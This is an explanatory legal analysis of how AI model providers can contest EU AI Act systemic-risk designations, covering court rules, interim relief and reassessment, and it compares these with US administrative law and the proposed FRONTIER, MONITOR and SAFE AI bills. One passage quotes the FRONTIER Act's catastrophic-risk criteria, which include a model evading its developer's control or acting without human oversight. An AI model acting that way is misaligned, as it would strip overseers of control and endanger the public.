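Meta and TikTok won their cases a week after Zalando lost. Very large platforms pay the Commission an annual supervision fee that depends partly on how many users they have. Companies had counted their users in different ways, so the Commission devised a common method for 2023 that used data from two market-research firms, SensorTower and Similarweb. It attached the method to each company's fee decision.

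In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union held that the Commission should have set out its method for counting users in a delegated act instead of attaching it to individual decisions. The DSA requires the detailed method for calculating fees to be in a delegated act, and the judges held that the way of counting users was an essential part of that calculation. The Commission therefore could not avoid the checks on delegated acts, which require it to consult experts from the member states before adoption and allow Parliament and the Council to object. The judges found nothing wrong with using a common method or outside data.

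The Commission argued that the annex merely explained its reasoning, but the judges found that its wording, content and length showed it was a general rule for all platforms. The Commission also argued that a detailed delegated act would need frequent updates. The judges answered that the DSA provides for delegated acts precisely because technology and markets change. They also rejected the Commission's concern about business secrets, since the annex contained none.

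TikTok and Meta did not get their money back. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the judges kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, because nobody had shown that the companies didn't owe a fee. The Commission can use that time to adopt the method properly. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Commission could add the method to its existing delegated regulation instead of writing a new one.

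The Commission appealed the Meta judgment on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act supervisory fee*. MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) confirms that it appealed the TikTok judgment too. A provider should check the outcome of these appeals, and of Zalando's and Amazon's, before relying on any of the judgments.

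### Whether a capability threshold would fail in the same way

If the Commission applied a capability threshold without adopting a delegated act, a provider could cite the fee cases. Its chances of success would depend on how general the threshold was.

| What the Commission does without a delegated act | Likely outcome in court |
|---|---|
| Presumes high-impact capabilities above 5 × 10^24 operations instead of 10^25 | Annulment, because only a delegated act can change the threshold |
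| States in guidelines that any model scoring 80% on named benchmarks is in the class, then classifies models on that basis alone | Probably annulment |
| Attaches the same benchmarks and pass mark to every designation and treats the result as decisive | Probably annulment, though less certain |
| Uses the same benchmarks for several models but weighs the results with the other Annex XIII criteria each time | Probably no annulment on this ground |
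| Tests one model and explains why its results are equivalent to the leaders' | No annulment on this ground |

The provider's argument would start from Article 51(3) of the AI Act, under which the Commission "shall" use delegated acts to amend the compute threshold and to supplement benchmarks and indicators when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A pass mark that decides which models are in the class is at least as essential to it as the counting method was to the fee. The Commission's own guidelines would also help the provider, since they treat new benchmarks as a matter for a delegated act.

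The Commission's best answer is that the DSA's rules on designation differ from its rules on fees. For designation, the Commission "may" adopt a delegated act on how to count users. Euronews (2025) reported in March that the Commission had never done so, and that companies' counts could differ as a result. The General Court still upheld Zalando's designation and rejected its complaint about legal certainty. The AI Act falls between the DSA's two sets of rules, because it uses "shall" but adds "when necessary". Annex XIII also directs the Commission to consider benchmarks and evaluations, which gives it a legal basis for testing a model without adopting further rules.

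That answer is convincing for an individual assessment but not for a fixed pass mark. If the Commission applied the same mark to every model, it would be making a general rule without involving the member states, Parliament and the Council. It could reduce the risk by publishing the tests it normally uses and leaving the result open in each case. Providers would then find designations harder to predict, because they would know the benchmarks but not the score that puts a model in the class.

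A hidden pass mark would be harder to challenge, because the provider would first have to find it. The provider could compare the Commission's published decisions and request any internal scoring instructions when it asks for access to the file. If four decisions on very different models all treat the same ten-point gap as decisive, the Commission would have trouble claiming that it assessed each model individually.

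A provider that won on this ground might do better than TikTok and Meta. The judges kept the fee decisions in effect because the companies' duty to pay was not in doubt. If the pass mark were unlawful, it would be uncertain whether the provider had any extra duties, so the court would have less reason to preserve the designation. The Commission would probably argue that a dangerous model should not go unsupervised in the meantime, and a court might accept this if other evidence in the file pointed to a serious risk. Otherwise the Commission would have to adopt the delegated act and designate the model again, and the provider's duties would normally start only with the new decision.

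## Obligations during a dispute and later reassessment

A provider that challenges a classification in court must still meet the obligations it disputes until the case ends, and by then the model may no longer be among the most capable. The provider can ask a judge to suspend the decision, but EU judges rarely do so. If the Commission designated the model under Annex XIII, the provider can also request a reassessment after six months.

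### Duties while the dispute runs

Neither a rebuttal nor a lawsuit suspends the Article 55 duties. The European Commission states this for rebuttals in its guidelines. The rule for lawsuits comes from Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and it exists because an EU institution's decision counts as lawful until a court annuls it.

The duties start when the model passes the compute threshold or, for an Annex XIII designation, when the Commission informs the provider. There is no transition period in either case. By contrast, ByteDance had six months to prepare after its designation under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), and the first platforms designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA) had four. The Commission can hardly expect a complete risk assessment from an AI provider on the first day, but the provider should start work as soon as it learns that a designation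 is likely.

A provider can carry out the duties without conceding that the designation is correct, and it can state in writing that it is complying under protest. It should also record what each duty costs, because it will need those figures if it asks a court for a suspension or later claims damages.

A provider that simply waits for the dispute to be resolved also risks interim measures. Article 5(3) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 allows the Commission to impose these before proceedings for a fine begin, and they can include an order that keeps a model off the market. The Commission can act only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act, and if it has made a prima facie finding that the provider infringed the Act. A provider infringes the Act if it neglects its Article 55 duties during the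 dispute, but not by disputing the classification itself. The regulation sets no maximum duration for interim measures and doesn't expressly require the Commission to hear the provider first, though the Charter's right to be heard still applies.

The provider could challenge such an order in court, arguing that the Commission adopted the regulation under powers to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and that keeping a product off the market goes well beyond those powers. The Commission would reply that Article 93 of the Act already lets it have a provider restrict or withdraw a model. No court has ruled on this, and the outcome may depend on whether judges treat the interim power as a faster version of Article 93 or as a new power.

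### How a court can suspend a decision

Interim relief is a temporary court order that protects a party until the judgment. The provider first files its action for annulment, then applies for relief in a separate document. The court's president normally decides alone, sometimes without a hearing. In *TikTok Raises the Ante Before the General Court*, Ribera Martínez (2023) explains the three conditions for relief and notes that judges rarely find them all met.

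- There must be a prima facie case, meaning that the provider's grounds for annulment do not look baseless.
- The matter must be urgent, meaning that the provider would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment.
- The provider's interest in a suspension must outweigh the interest in applying the decision immediately.

Companies struggle to prove urgency because their harm is usually financial, and judges assume that it can be compensated later. Judges make exceptions if the loss would threaten the company's survival, would substantially affect its market share, or is impossible to quantify. A provider cannot show irreparable harm merely by pointing out that damages claims against the Commission seldom succeed. It must also include its evidence in the application, because judges accept later additions only in exceptional cases.

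### ByteDance's and Amazon's attempts

ByteDance sued on 16 November 2023 and asked for a suspension four days later. It wanted relief before its duties began on 6 March 2024, above all from having to get users' consent before combining their data across services and having to submit an audited description of how TikTok profiles its users. The President of the General Court (2024) refused on 9 February 2024. He found no urgency, so he did not examine the other two conditions for a suspension.

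ByteDance had argued that the description would expose its business secrets. The President answered that the full version goes only to the Commission and, through it, to the EU's data protection board. The public gets an overview that the company writes and can omit secrets from. ByteDance also feared that the consent rule would keep it out of a growing market (not named in the published order). But it had no evidence of how many users would refuse consent, and it supplied "practically no figures" on its losses. It called the harm impossible to quantify, yet submitted an estimate of it. The President also noted that the court had agreed to expedite the main case.

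In July 2023 Amazon asked the General Court to suspend its DSA duties to offer product recommendations that don't rely on profiling and to publish a searchable register of the advertisements in its store. Within about three weeks the court suspended the designation while it considered the request. On 27 September 2023 its President suspended only the publication of the register, so Amazon still had to compile it. Wolters Kluwer's *Amazon's Interim Relief to Suspend Obligations on Online Advertising Transparency* warned in its subtitle against generalizing from this one success. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice rejects Amazon’s request to suspend its obligation* reports that the Court of Justice annulled the suspension on 27 March 2024.

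In *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024), the Vice-President of the Court of Justice of the EU accepted that Amazon had a prima facie case and that the matter was urgent. The register would reveal precise commercial information, and nobody could calculate the resulting loss because nobody could identify everyone who had read it.

Amazon lost on the balance of interests. If it later won the main case, it could stop updating the register, so a judgment would still be useful to it. Advertising brought in only 7% of its revenue, and the company's survival was not at stake. But a suspension could delay the DSA's protections by several years and would subject Amazon to lighter rules than other designated platforms.

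Even so, the attempt spared Amazon from publishing the register for about seven months from late August 2023, when its duties would otherwise have begun. A delay that long could cover most of an AI model's time at the frontier.

### What harm a model provider could show

Applied to the AI Act, the two orders suggest that most of the obvious complaints would fail.

| Claimed harm | Likely response of the judge |
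|---|---|
| Cost of evaluations, reports and security work | Not irreparable, because the provider can claim the money later |
| Secrets in documents sent to the AI Office | Weak, because officials must keep them confidential and competitors don't see them |
| An unreleased model's name on the Commission's public list | Plausible if it would reveal a secret project, though the provider should first ask the Commission to leave the name out under Article 52(6) |
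| Customers who leave for a rival outside the class | Weak, unless a legal or structural obstacle would prevent the provider from winning them back |
| Theft of the model's parameters after an outside test | Hypothetical until the Commission demands access, and the provider can challenge that demand separately |
| Insolvency of a small company | Strong, if accounts prove it and no parent company can pay |

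A provider that obtains an expedited procedure may weaken its own request for a suspension. Suppose a small company breaks even, has €12 million in cash and would spend €1 million a month on the extra duties. It would run out of money after a year, long before the judgment in an ordinary case. But if the court expedited the case and ruled within eight months, the company could survive until the judgment.

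An expert report helps only if it estimates how likely the harm is. Amazon submitted a report to argue that sellers who left its store might not return. The Vice-President gave it little weight because it only listed possibilities.

On the balance of interests, the Commission could argue that a serious incident with an AI model might be irreversible, whereas suspending Amazon's register would only have delayed the DSA's benefits. The provider could answer that a late annulment is worth less to it than to Amazon. Amazon will probably still run its store years after the judgment, but a model may be obsolete by then, and the annulment would release the provider from duties it had already performed. The Commission would probably win this argument too, because the duties do not stop the provider from selling the model while the case is pending.

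A suspension also helps a provider only if the decision created the provider's duties. If a judge suspended the rejection of a rebuttal, the compute presumption would still apply. The provider would have to request a different order under Article 279 of the Treaty, such as one barring the Commission from fining it until the judgment. Judges are reluctant to direct the Commission in this way, so interim relief is mainly useful against Annex XIII designations.

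### How long proceedings take

The General Court has now decided several challenges to designations under the DMA and DSA, and only ByteDance got a judgment within a year.

| Company | Commission's decision | General Court's judgment | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (expedited) | 5 September 2023 | 17 July 2024 | 10 months |
| Zalando | April 2023 | 3 September 2025 | 28 months |
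| Meta | 5 September 2023 | 3 June 2026 | 33 months |
| Apple | 5 September 2023 | 8 July 2026 | 34 months |

Pingen (2024), in *DMA*, says ByteDance's case took eight months, counting from the lawsuit rather than the designation. The appeal has been much slower. ByteDance filed it on 26 September 2024, did not get a hearing until May 2026, and still appears to be waiting for a judgment more than three years after its designation.

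An expedited procedure normally allows only one round of written arguments, which suits a dispute about the meaning of "the most advanced" better than one about the evidence in 200 transcripts. The court can also refuse to expedite a case it considers too complex.

AI models become outdated much faster than these cases are decided. In 2026, the US evaluator CAISI found that freely downloadable Chinese models were about six to eight months behind the leading American ones. The timeline below applies that lag and the length of the real cases to a hypothetical model released on the day it is designated under Annex XIII.

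| Date | Event | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2027 | The Commission informs the provider of the designation, and the duties begin | Guidelines |
| 2 March 2027 | The provider sues and requests a suspension and an expedited procedure | The deadline for suing would be 12 April |
| Late May 2027 | The court's president decides on the suspension | ByteDance waited 81 days |
| 2 August 2027 | First day on which the provider can request a reassessment | Article 52(5) |
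| August to October 2027 | Freely downloadable models catch up with the model | Lag of six to eight months |
| Early November 2027 | Judgment in an expedited case | ByteDance |
| June 2029 | Judgment in an ordinary case | Zalando |
| December 2029 | Judgment in a slow ordinary case | Apple |

The provider can request a reassessment about three months before a court is likely to rule, even under an expedited procedure. It can pursue both remedies at once, and usually should, because a court can correct mistakes in the Commission's original designation, while a reassessment deals with what has changed since.

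### Winning after the ruling has ceased to matter

A company may have to comply with a designation that a court later annuls, as Meta did with Marketplace. Meta was subject to the DMA's duties for Marketplace for about a year. The Commission removed Marketplace from its list in April 2025 because it no longer had enough business users, and the court annulled the designation in June 2026. A Commission spokesperson therefore called the effect of the judgment "limited" in Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation as gatekeeper* (2026). Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026) likewise described the ruling as largely procedural.

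A court can close a case if the applicant no longer has anything to gain from a judgment, but this isn't automatic. In October 2026 the General Court ruled on a 2024 case brought by Technius, the company behind the adult site Stripchat. *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (InfoEUROPA, 2026) reports that the court found Technius still had an interest in a ruling. The court then upheld the designation, according to *Il Tribunale UE conferma* (Baldari, 2026). By contrast, Xinhua reports that in July the court held Apple's actions over iMessage inadmissible. This was presumably because the Commission had never designated that service.

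An AI provider can still benefit from a late annulment. If the Commission fined it for neglecting the Article 55 duties, annulling the Annex XIII designation would remove the basis for the fine. A ruling on the meaning of the Act would also help the provider with its next model. It would not get back the time its engineers spent on evaluations.

Despite this, the argument for applying the duties during the dispute is strong. If suing suspended them, every provider would have a reason to sue. If litigation took 28 months and the model stayed at the frontier for at most eight, the duties would begin about 20 months after competitors had caught up. The duties are also most useful early, before anyone knows everything the model can do and, in an open release, before anyone has downloaded the parameters. Courthouse News reported that the Commission used similar reasoning in ByteDance's appeal.

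Providers whose models never belonged in the class must still meet the duties during a dispute. That is unfair to them, but the duties cost money and don't prevent a release, so imposing them early seems the lesser harm. This defence is weaker when the Commission causes the delay. It has no deadline for deciding on a rebuttal, and an acceptance isn't retroactive, so a provider with good arguments could carry the extra duties for a year because officials were slow. A deadline like the DMA's 45 working days would remove much of the unfairness without suspending the duties.

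### Reassessment under Article 52(5)

A provider whose model the Commission designated under Annex XIII can ask it to reassess whether the model still presents systemic risks. The provider has to wait at least six months after the designation and give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation.

The Commission must take the provider's request into account but only "may" decide to reassess. It could therefore read the request, explain why the reasons are insufficient and decline to reassess. Article 52(5) sets no deadline for a reply and does not suspend the provider's duties while the request is pending. The DMA, by contrast, requires the Commission to review every designation at least once every three years, even if nobody asks.

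If the Commission reassesses the model and maintains the designation, the provider can request another reassessment six months later. The Act sets no waiting period if the Commission refuses to reassess, so a provider could argue that it may file again immediately, though it would need better reasons.

The word "new" excludes most arguments the provider could have made against the original decision. If the Commission's grader marked correct answers as wrong, the provider should have sued within the time limit. The outcome is less clear if the error is discovered later, for example when a benchmark's publisher announces that a third of its answer key was faulty. The error existed before the designation, but the provider could argue that the announcement is a reason that has arisen since. The Commission would be wise to accept this argument, because otherwise it would knowingly rely on a bad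 test.

Falling user numbers are the most straightforward new reason for reassessment, and Marketplace left the DMA list because of them. New safeguards are probably the least promising reason, since the Commission doesn't accept mitigations as grounds for keeping a model out of the class in the first place.

### Whether a moving frontier is a new reason

The provider will often want to argue that its model hasn't changed but that others have since become more advanced. The Act supports this argument because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. In its guidelines, the European Commission also says that the term does not refer to "a fixed level of capabilities" and that it expects the required level to change over time. If later models can raise that level above a new model's capabilities, they should also be able to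 raise it above those of a model the Commission has already designated. A competitor's release after the designation is also an objective and new reason for reassessment.

The Commission has a good reply to a provider that argues competitors have overtaken its model. Article 52(5) requires the Commission to judge the model on the Annex XIII criteria, and better competitors do not reduce the model's parameters, training data or number of users. A designation that rested mainly on reach could therefore survive even if the model's capabilities had become ordinary.

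Second, the guidelines link the required level to how "risks evolve" as well as to rising capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in February doesn't become harmless in August because a better one has appeared. The provider might respond that if older models can give the same help, the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced ones. This argument fits the Act's definition of systemic risk but would be more persuasive with evidence that society had also become better protected.

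On balance, an advance in the frontier should count as a new reason when the designation depended mainly on capability. To win the reassessment, the provider still has to show that the gap between its model and the frontier is now large enough, and that no separate risk or impact keeps the model in the class.

Suppose the Commission counts a model as matching the leaders if it scores within ten percentage points of them on its programming test, and designates a model that scored 74% when the leaders scored 80%. Eight months later, the leaders score 95%. The model's old score is now 21 points behind, but the provider can't rely on it, because better software and prompts may bring the same model to 86%, which would still count as a match. The provider should retest both its own model and the current leaders with today's tools.

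The provider should also add a harder test if the leading models are close to the maximum score. On a test with a maximum score of 100%, a model that stays at 86% can never be more than 14 points behind, however much the leaders improve. If the provider has improved the model since its designation, it has to test the newest version, which the Commission counts as the same model.

### What is left to other providers

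Article 52(5) covers only Annex XIII designations, so it offers no reassessment to a provider that notified the Commission and stayed in the class, or to one whose model the Commission designated because the provider failed to notify. The legislators may have thought reassessment made little sense for these models, since a model that has passed 10^25 operations will never drop below that figure. They also gave the Commission the power to raise the threshold, but until it does, a model can stay in the class through the compute presumption long after it has fallen behind newer models.

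A provider whose rebuttal is likely to fail should therefore ask the Commission to include conditions for a later reassessment in its rejection, although the guidelines don't provide for this. Without such conditions, the provider can still ask the Commission under general EU law to re-examine the final decision because of substantial new facts. If the Commission refuses, the provider could challenge the refusal in court, but it would first have to show that the facts are both new and substantial. Otherwise the court would treat the refusal as merely confirming the old decision, which the provider can no longer contest.

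The provider could also invoke equal treatment. Two models could have the same capabilities and fall equally far behind the leading models, but one may have entered the class through an Annex XIII designation and the other through notification. Only the provider of the designated model has an express right to request a reassessment, even though the other provider reported its model as the law required. The Commission would have trouble justifying that difference once the notified model was clearly no longer among the most capable. It could more easily justify refusing a provider that had hidden its model.

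A provider might also argue that its model leaves the class automatically when it falls behind the most advanced models, because Article 51 applies to a model that "has" high-impact capabilities. Stopping the duties on that basis would be risky, because the presumption still applies to the model and the provider could face a fine if the Commission disagreed.

A higher compute threshold would help many providers at once. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 operations, a model trained with 2.3 × 10^25 would no longer be presumed to be in the class. The model could still be in the class if its capabilities matched those of the leading models, but its provider would no longer have to disprove that.

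## Contesting such decisions in the United States and South Korea

An American developer would dispute similar kinds of test results to a European one, but under different rules. Congress has not passed a law that puts AI models in a stricter class because of their measured capabilities. Three proposals pending in December 2026 would let the federal government block dangerous models, and courts would review its decisions largely under general administrative law. South Korea already has a procedure for asking a ministry to classify an AI system, but the classification depends mainly on the system's use.

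### How an American court reviews an agency's finding

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a company can ask a federal court to set aside an agency's decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". The decision has to be final and have legal consequences. A test report that the agency hasn't yet acted on would usually not qualify.

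The Supreme Court explained the test in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v State Farm* (1983). The federal car-safety agency had dropped a rule requiring cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts because it doubted that the belts would work. The court ruled against the agency because it had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency also fails the test if it relies on factors that Congress didn't want it to consider, gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to be a matter of expert judgement.

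Suppose the Commerce Department bars a developer from publishing a model's parameters because the model completed 148 of 200 hacking tasks. The developer would have a good case if the department had ignored evidence that 60 of the solutions were already online. Its case would be weak if the department had considered the leak, rerun the test with new tasks and explained why it still found the model dangerous.

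Judges normally look only at the agency's record, which is the material the agency had when it decided. They also consider only the reasons the agency gave at the time, so government lawyers can't defend a weak finding with a better argument they thought of later. A developer therefore has to submit its own test logs and expert reports before the decision. It can ask the court to add documents that the agency left out of the record, but courts will rarely admit results from tests run after the decision.

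Judges defer to the agency on scientific questions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the US Supreme Court upheld a nuclear regulator's assumption that permanently stored waste would release no radioactivity. It said courts should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. Forecasts of what a new model could do in an attacker's hands fit that description well, but a count of the tasks the model completed does not.

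In *Loper Bright Enterprises v Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court overruled a 40-year-old doctrine that made courts accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Courts now decide the best reading themselves, though they may find the agency's view persuasive. If Congress expressly gives an agency the power to define a term, the court checks only that the agency stayed within that power and used it reasonably.

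A developer should therefore present its case as a legal dispute where it can truthfully do so. A judge will decide afresh whether the department misread the word "imminent", but will defer to the department's assessment of the model's hacking ability. EU courts make a similar distinction between legal questions and technical assessments.

Suing doesn't suspend the agency's decision. A court can suspend it if the developer is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and if the balance of interests and the public interest favour suspension. Financial losses may count for more than they do in Luxembourg, because the federal government's immunity usually prevents a company from recovering them later. Some American judges treat unrecoverable losses as irreparable, but judges in Washington, D.C., often require the losses to be severe as well.

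The government can avoid most of this review through its choice of legal power. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. If the Commerce Department restricted a model's parameters as a controlled export, the developer would be largely limited to constitutional claims and the argument that the department had clearly exceeded its powers.

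### MetLife's challenge to its designation

The closest American precedent concerns an insurance company. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Council can place a nonbank company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's financial distress, or its size and activities, could threaten U.S. financial stability.

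In September 2014, the Council proposed to designate MetLife, the country's largest life insurer. It held an oral hearing in November and designated the company on 18 December. MetLife sued in January 2015. On 30 March 2016, in *MetLife v Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington struck down the designation for three reasons.

First, the Council had departed from its own guidance without admitting it. The 2012 guidance divided six factors into two groups. Size, interconnectedness and the difficulty of replacing the company's services were used to assess how much its distress would hurt others. Debt, liquidity risk and existing supervision were used to assess how vulnerable it was to distress. In MetLife's case, the Council assumed that the company was in distress and used all six factors to assess the consequences. It argued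 that the guidance had never required it to assess MetLife's vulnerability. The judge disagreed. An agency may change its policy, but it must acknowledge and explain the change.

Second, the Council had not shown that the consequences would be serious enough. Its guidance defined a threat to financial stability as one that could significantly damage the broader economy. The Council had added up other companies' exposures to MetLife without accounting for collateral and other protections, but had not estimated those companies' losses or explained how the losses would destabilise the market.

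Third, the Council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The statute required it to consider any other risk-related factors it deemed "appropriate". Nine months before Judge Collyer's ruling, the Supreme Court had held in *Michigan v EPA* (2015) that a regulator directed to act when "appropriate and necessary" must consider costs. She applied the same reasoning. MetLife had argued that expensive new rules could make it more vulnerable to distress, so in her view cost was also relevant to risk.

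MetLife had also argued that it fell outside the statutory definition of a company the Council could designate, but the judge rejected that argument. She did not need to decide its constitutional complaints, which included limited access to the Council's record.

The government appealed, but the parties agreed to end the appeal in January 2018, before the higher court ruled. The judgment therefore doesn't bind other judges, even in the same court. The Council rewrote its guidance in 2019 to require assessing likelihood and comparing costs and benefits, then dropped both requirements in 2023.

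### Which reasons would apply to a model

The point about unexplained departures from guidance would apply to AI models almost unchanged. Suppose an agency publishes a method that involves testing each model ten times and comparing the results with what a person can do with a search engine. If it then restricts a model after a single run with no comparison, the developer can cite *MetLife* without having to prove the result wrong. The agency can protect itself by explaining why it changed the method. It can also do so by not publishing a method, but that would make it harder to show that it treats developers consistently.

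The statute determines whether the agency also has to estimate the harm. If a law placed the most capable models in a class, as the EU's AI Act arguably does, the agency would need to prove capability and little else. If the law required the agency to show a threat to the public, a test score would not be enough. For example, if 40% of novices completed a laboratory task with the model's help and 10% completed it with a search engine, the agency would still have to explain how that difference could lead to an attack and roughly how serious the attack might be. It could not assume the worst at every step, as the Council did with MetLife's creditors.

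Judge Collyer's demand for projected losses is open to criticism, though. Nobody can forecast a financial crisis in detail, and a regulator that has to do so may never act in time. A regulator would face the same problem with a model that could help with a biological attack nobody has yet attempted. Another judge could rely on *Baltimore Gas* and accept a much rougher forecast, provided the agency stated its assumptions. The better reading of the two cases together is that an agency may be uncertain about the size of the harm but must explain how it would happen.

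The argument about costs is the hardest to reuse because it depended on the word "appropriate". If an emergency power applies whenever a model presents a specified danger, a developer has little basis for insisting that the agency weigh lost revenue. The developer could still argue that a total ban was unreasonable if the agency ignored a cheaper restriction that would have removed the danger.

### The FRONTIER Act

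*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals as of 4 December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act has two versions. Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the first in July, with Democrat Lori Trahan as a co-sponsor, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee. Trahan has since published a revision, which Obernolte has not formally joined. The July version would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, while the revision would leave stronger state laws in place. The procedure described below comes from the July version, and the revision may have changed it.

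The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. A developer whose model exceeds that figure can't avoid its duties by showing that the model is mediocre. The bill lets the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it. Heavier duties depend on the developer's revenue and spending on AI, not on how well its models perform.

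Capability becomes important in section 8, on emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

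- by giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Under this definition, a model's ranking among the best isn't enough to justify an order. The definition also limits a defence that EU providers may be able to use, that older models are just as dangerous. The bill excludes risks from information publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore point to a textbook containing the same instructions, but probably not to a rival's freely downloadable model.

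The word "imminent" is likely to cause the most argument. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk has to be imminent, but the harm may not have to be. The government could argue that a released model that could help build a weapon presents a risk today, even if nobody would finish the weapon for three years. The developer would answer that this reading leaves "imminent" with hardly any meaning in a section about emergencies. The government's reading fits the definition better than the developer's but fits the section's purpose less well. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide this without deferring to the Secretary. Courts would give the regulator more freedom over when a change to a model counts as a "substantial modification", because the bill expressly tells the regulator to set those criteria.

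### Hearings and court review under the July text

The Secretary would normally start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Unless the danger is too urgent, the Secretary must first notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem and be heard. The developer has ten days from receiving the order to apply for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the application. A provisional order lapses after 45 days or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first.

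| | Developer applies on day 1 | Developer applies on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest day for the hearing decision | 31 | 40 |
| Last day of the provisional order if the Secretary uses all the time allowed | 38 | 45 |
| Last day of a final order issued at that point, unless renewed | 128 | 135 |

The developer gains a week by applying for a hearing immediately. A Secretary who delays can also lose the power to issue a final order, which requires a provisional order that is still in effect and, if the developer applied for a hearing, a hearing decision. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order against substantially similar activity unless the facts are materially different. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the provider bears the consequences when the Commission is slow to decide on a rebuttal.

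At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes this as the burden of justifying the order, but the standard may be less demanding than that suggests. Federal procurement rules also require "adequate evidence" to suspend a contractor suspected of misconduct, and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts adopted that definition, the Secretary could win with evidence that fell short of "more likely than not". The hearing officer may also be someone the Secretary has chosen.

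A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the finding must also include a technical assessment that applies them. This requirement would write part of *MetLife* into law. A provisional order doesn't need a technical assessment. Final orders last 90 days, and the Secretary can renew them only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

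A developer can ask the Secretary at any time to lift an order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets its conditions or the danger has passed. New safeguards could therefore end a restriction, although they generally can't take a model out of the EU's systemic-risk class.

Despite this quick timetable, courts could not intervene against a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, the developer might never get a ruling on whether the delay to its release was lawful.

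Only the federal district court in Washington could review a final order, under the "arbitrary and capricious" test. The court would have to set a schedule within ten days and handle the case as fast as possible. Suing wouldn't suspend the order, and the bill allows the court to suspend one "only if" it determines that the order is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Read literally, this means a developer would have to win its case before getting any relief, and couldn't get the usual temporary suspension by showing that it is likely to win. That would be stricter than the EU rules on interim relief.

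The order might also expire before the case is decided, as in the EU. American courts can still decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and too short-lived for ordinary litigation, and disputes over 90-day orders could well qualify. The losing side would have 30 days to appeal. A developer that ignored an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day and could not dispute the order's validity as a defense, so it would have to sue to challenge the order.

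Developers would benefit considerably from a provision making section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who tried to use export controls for that purpose would have to follow the section 8 procedure instead. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives would let the developer sue over any restriction that bypassed that procedure.

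### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to his news release, carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues add that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

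The FRONTIER Act lets a developer release its model unless the Secretary makes a case against it, whereas licensing under MONITOR keeps the model off the market until the regulator is satisfied, so inconclusive evidence would block release only under MONITOR. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues doesn't cover burdens of proof or appeals, but in a formal American licensing hearing the applicant normally has to prove its case. Unless the bill provides otherwise, a developer could challenge a refusal in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, or ask a judge to compel a decision that the regulator had unreasonably delayed.

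The same Act protects developers that already have a licence. Before an agency withdraws one, it must normally give written notice of the facts and a chance to comply. It can skip both if the violation was wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. A regulator worried about a dangerous model would probably invoke that exception.

The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

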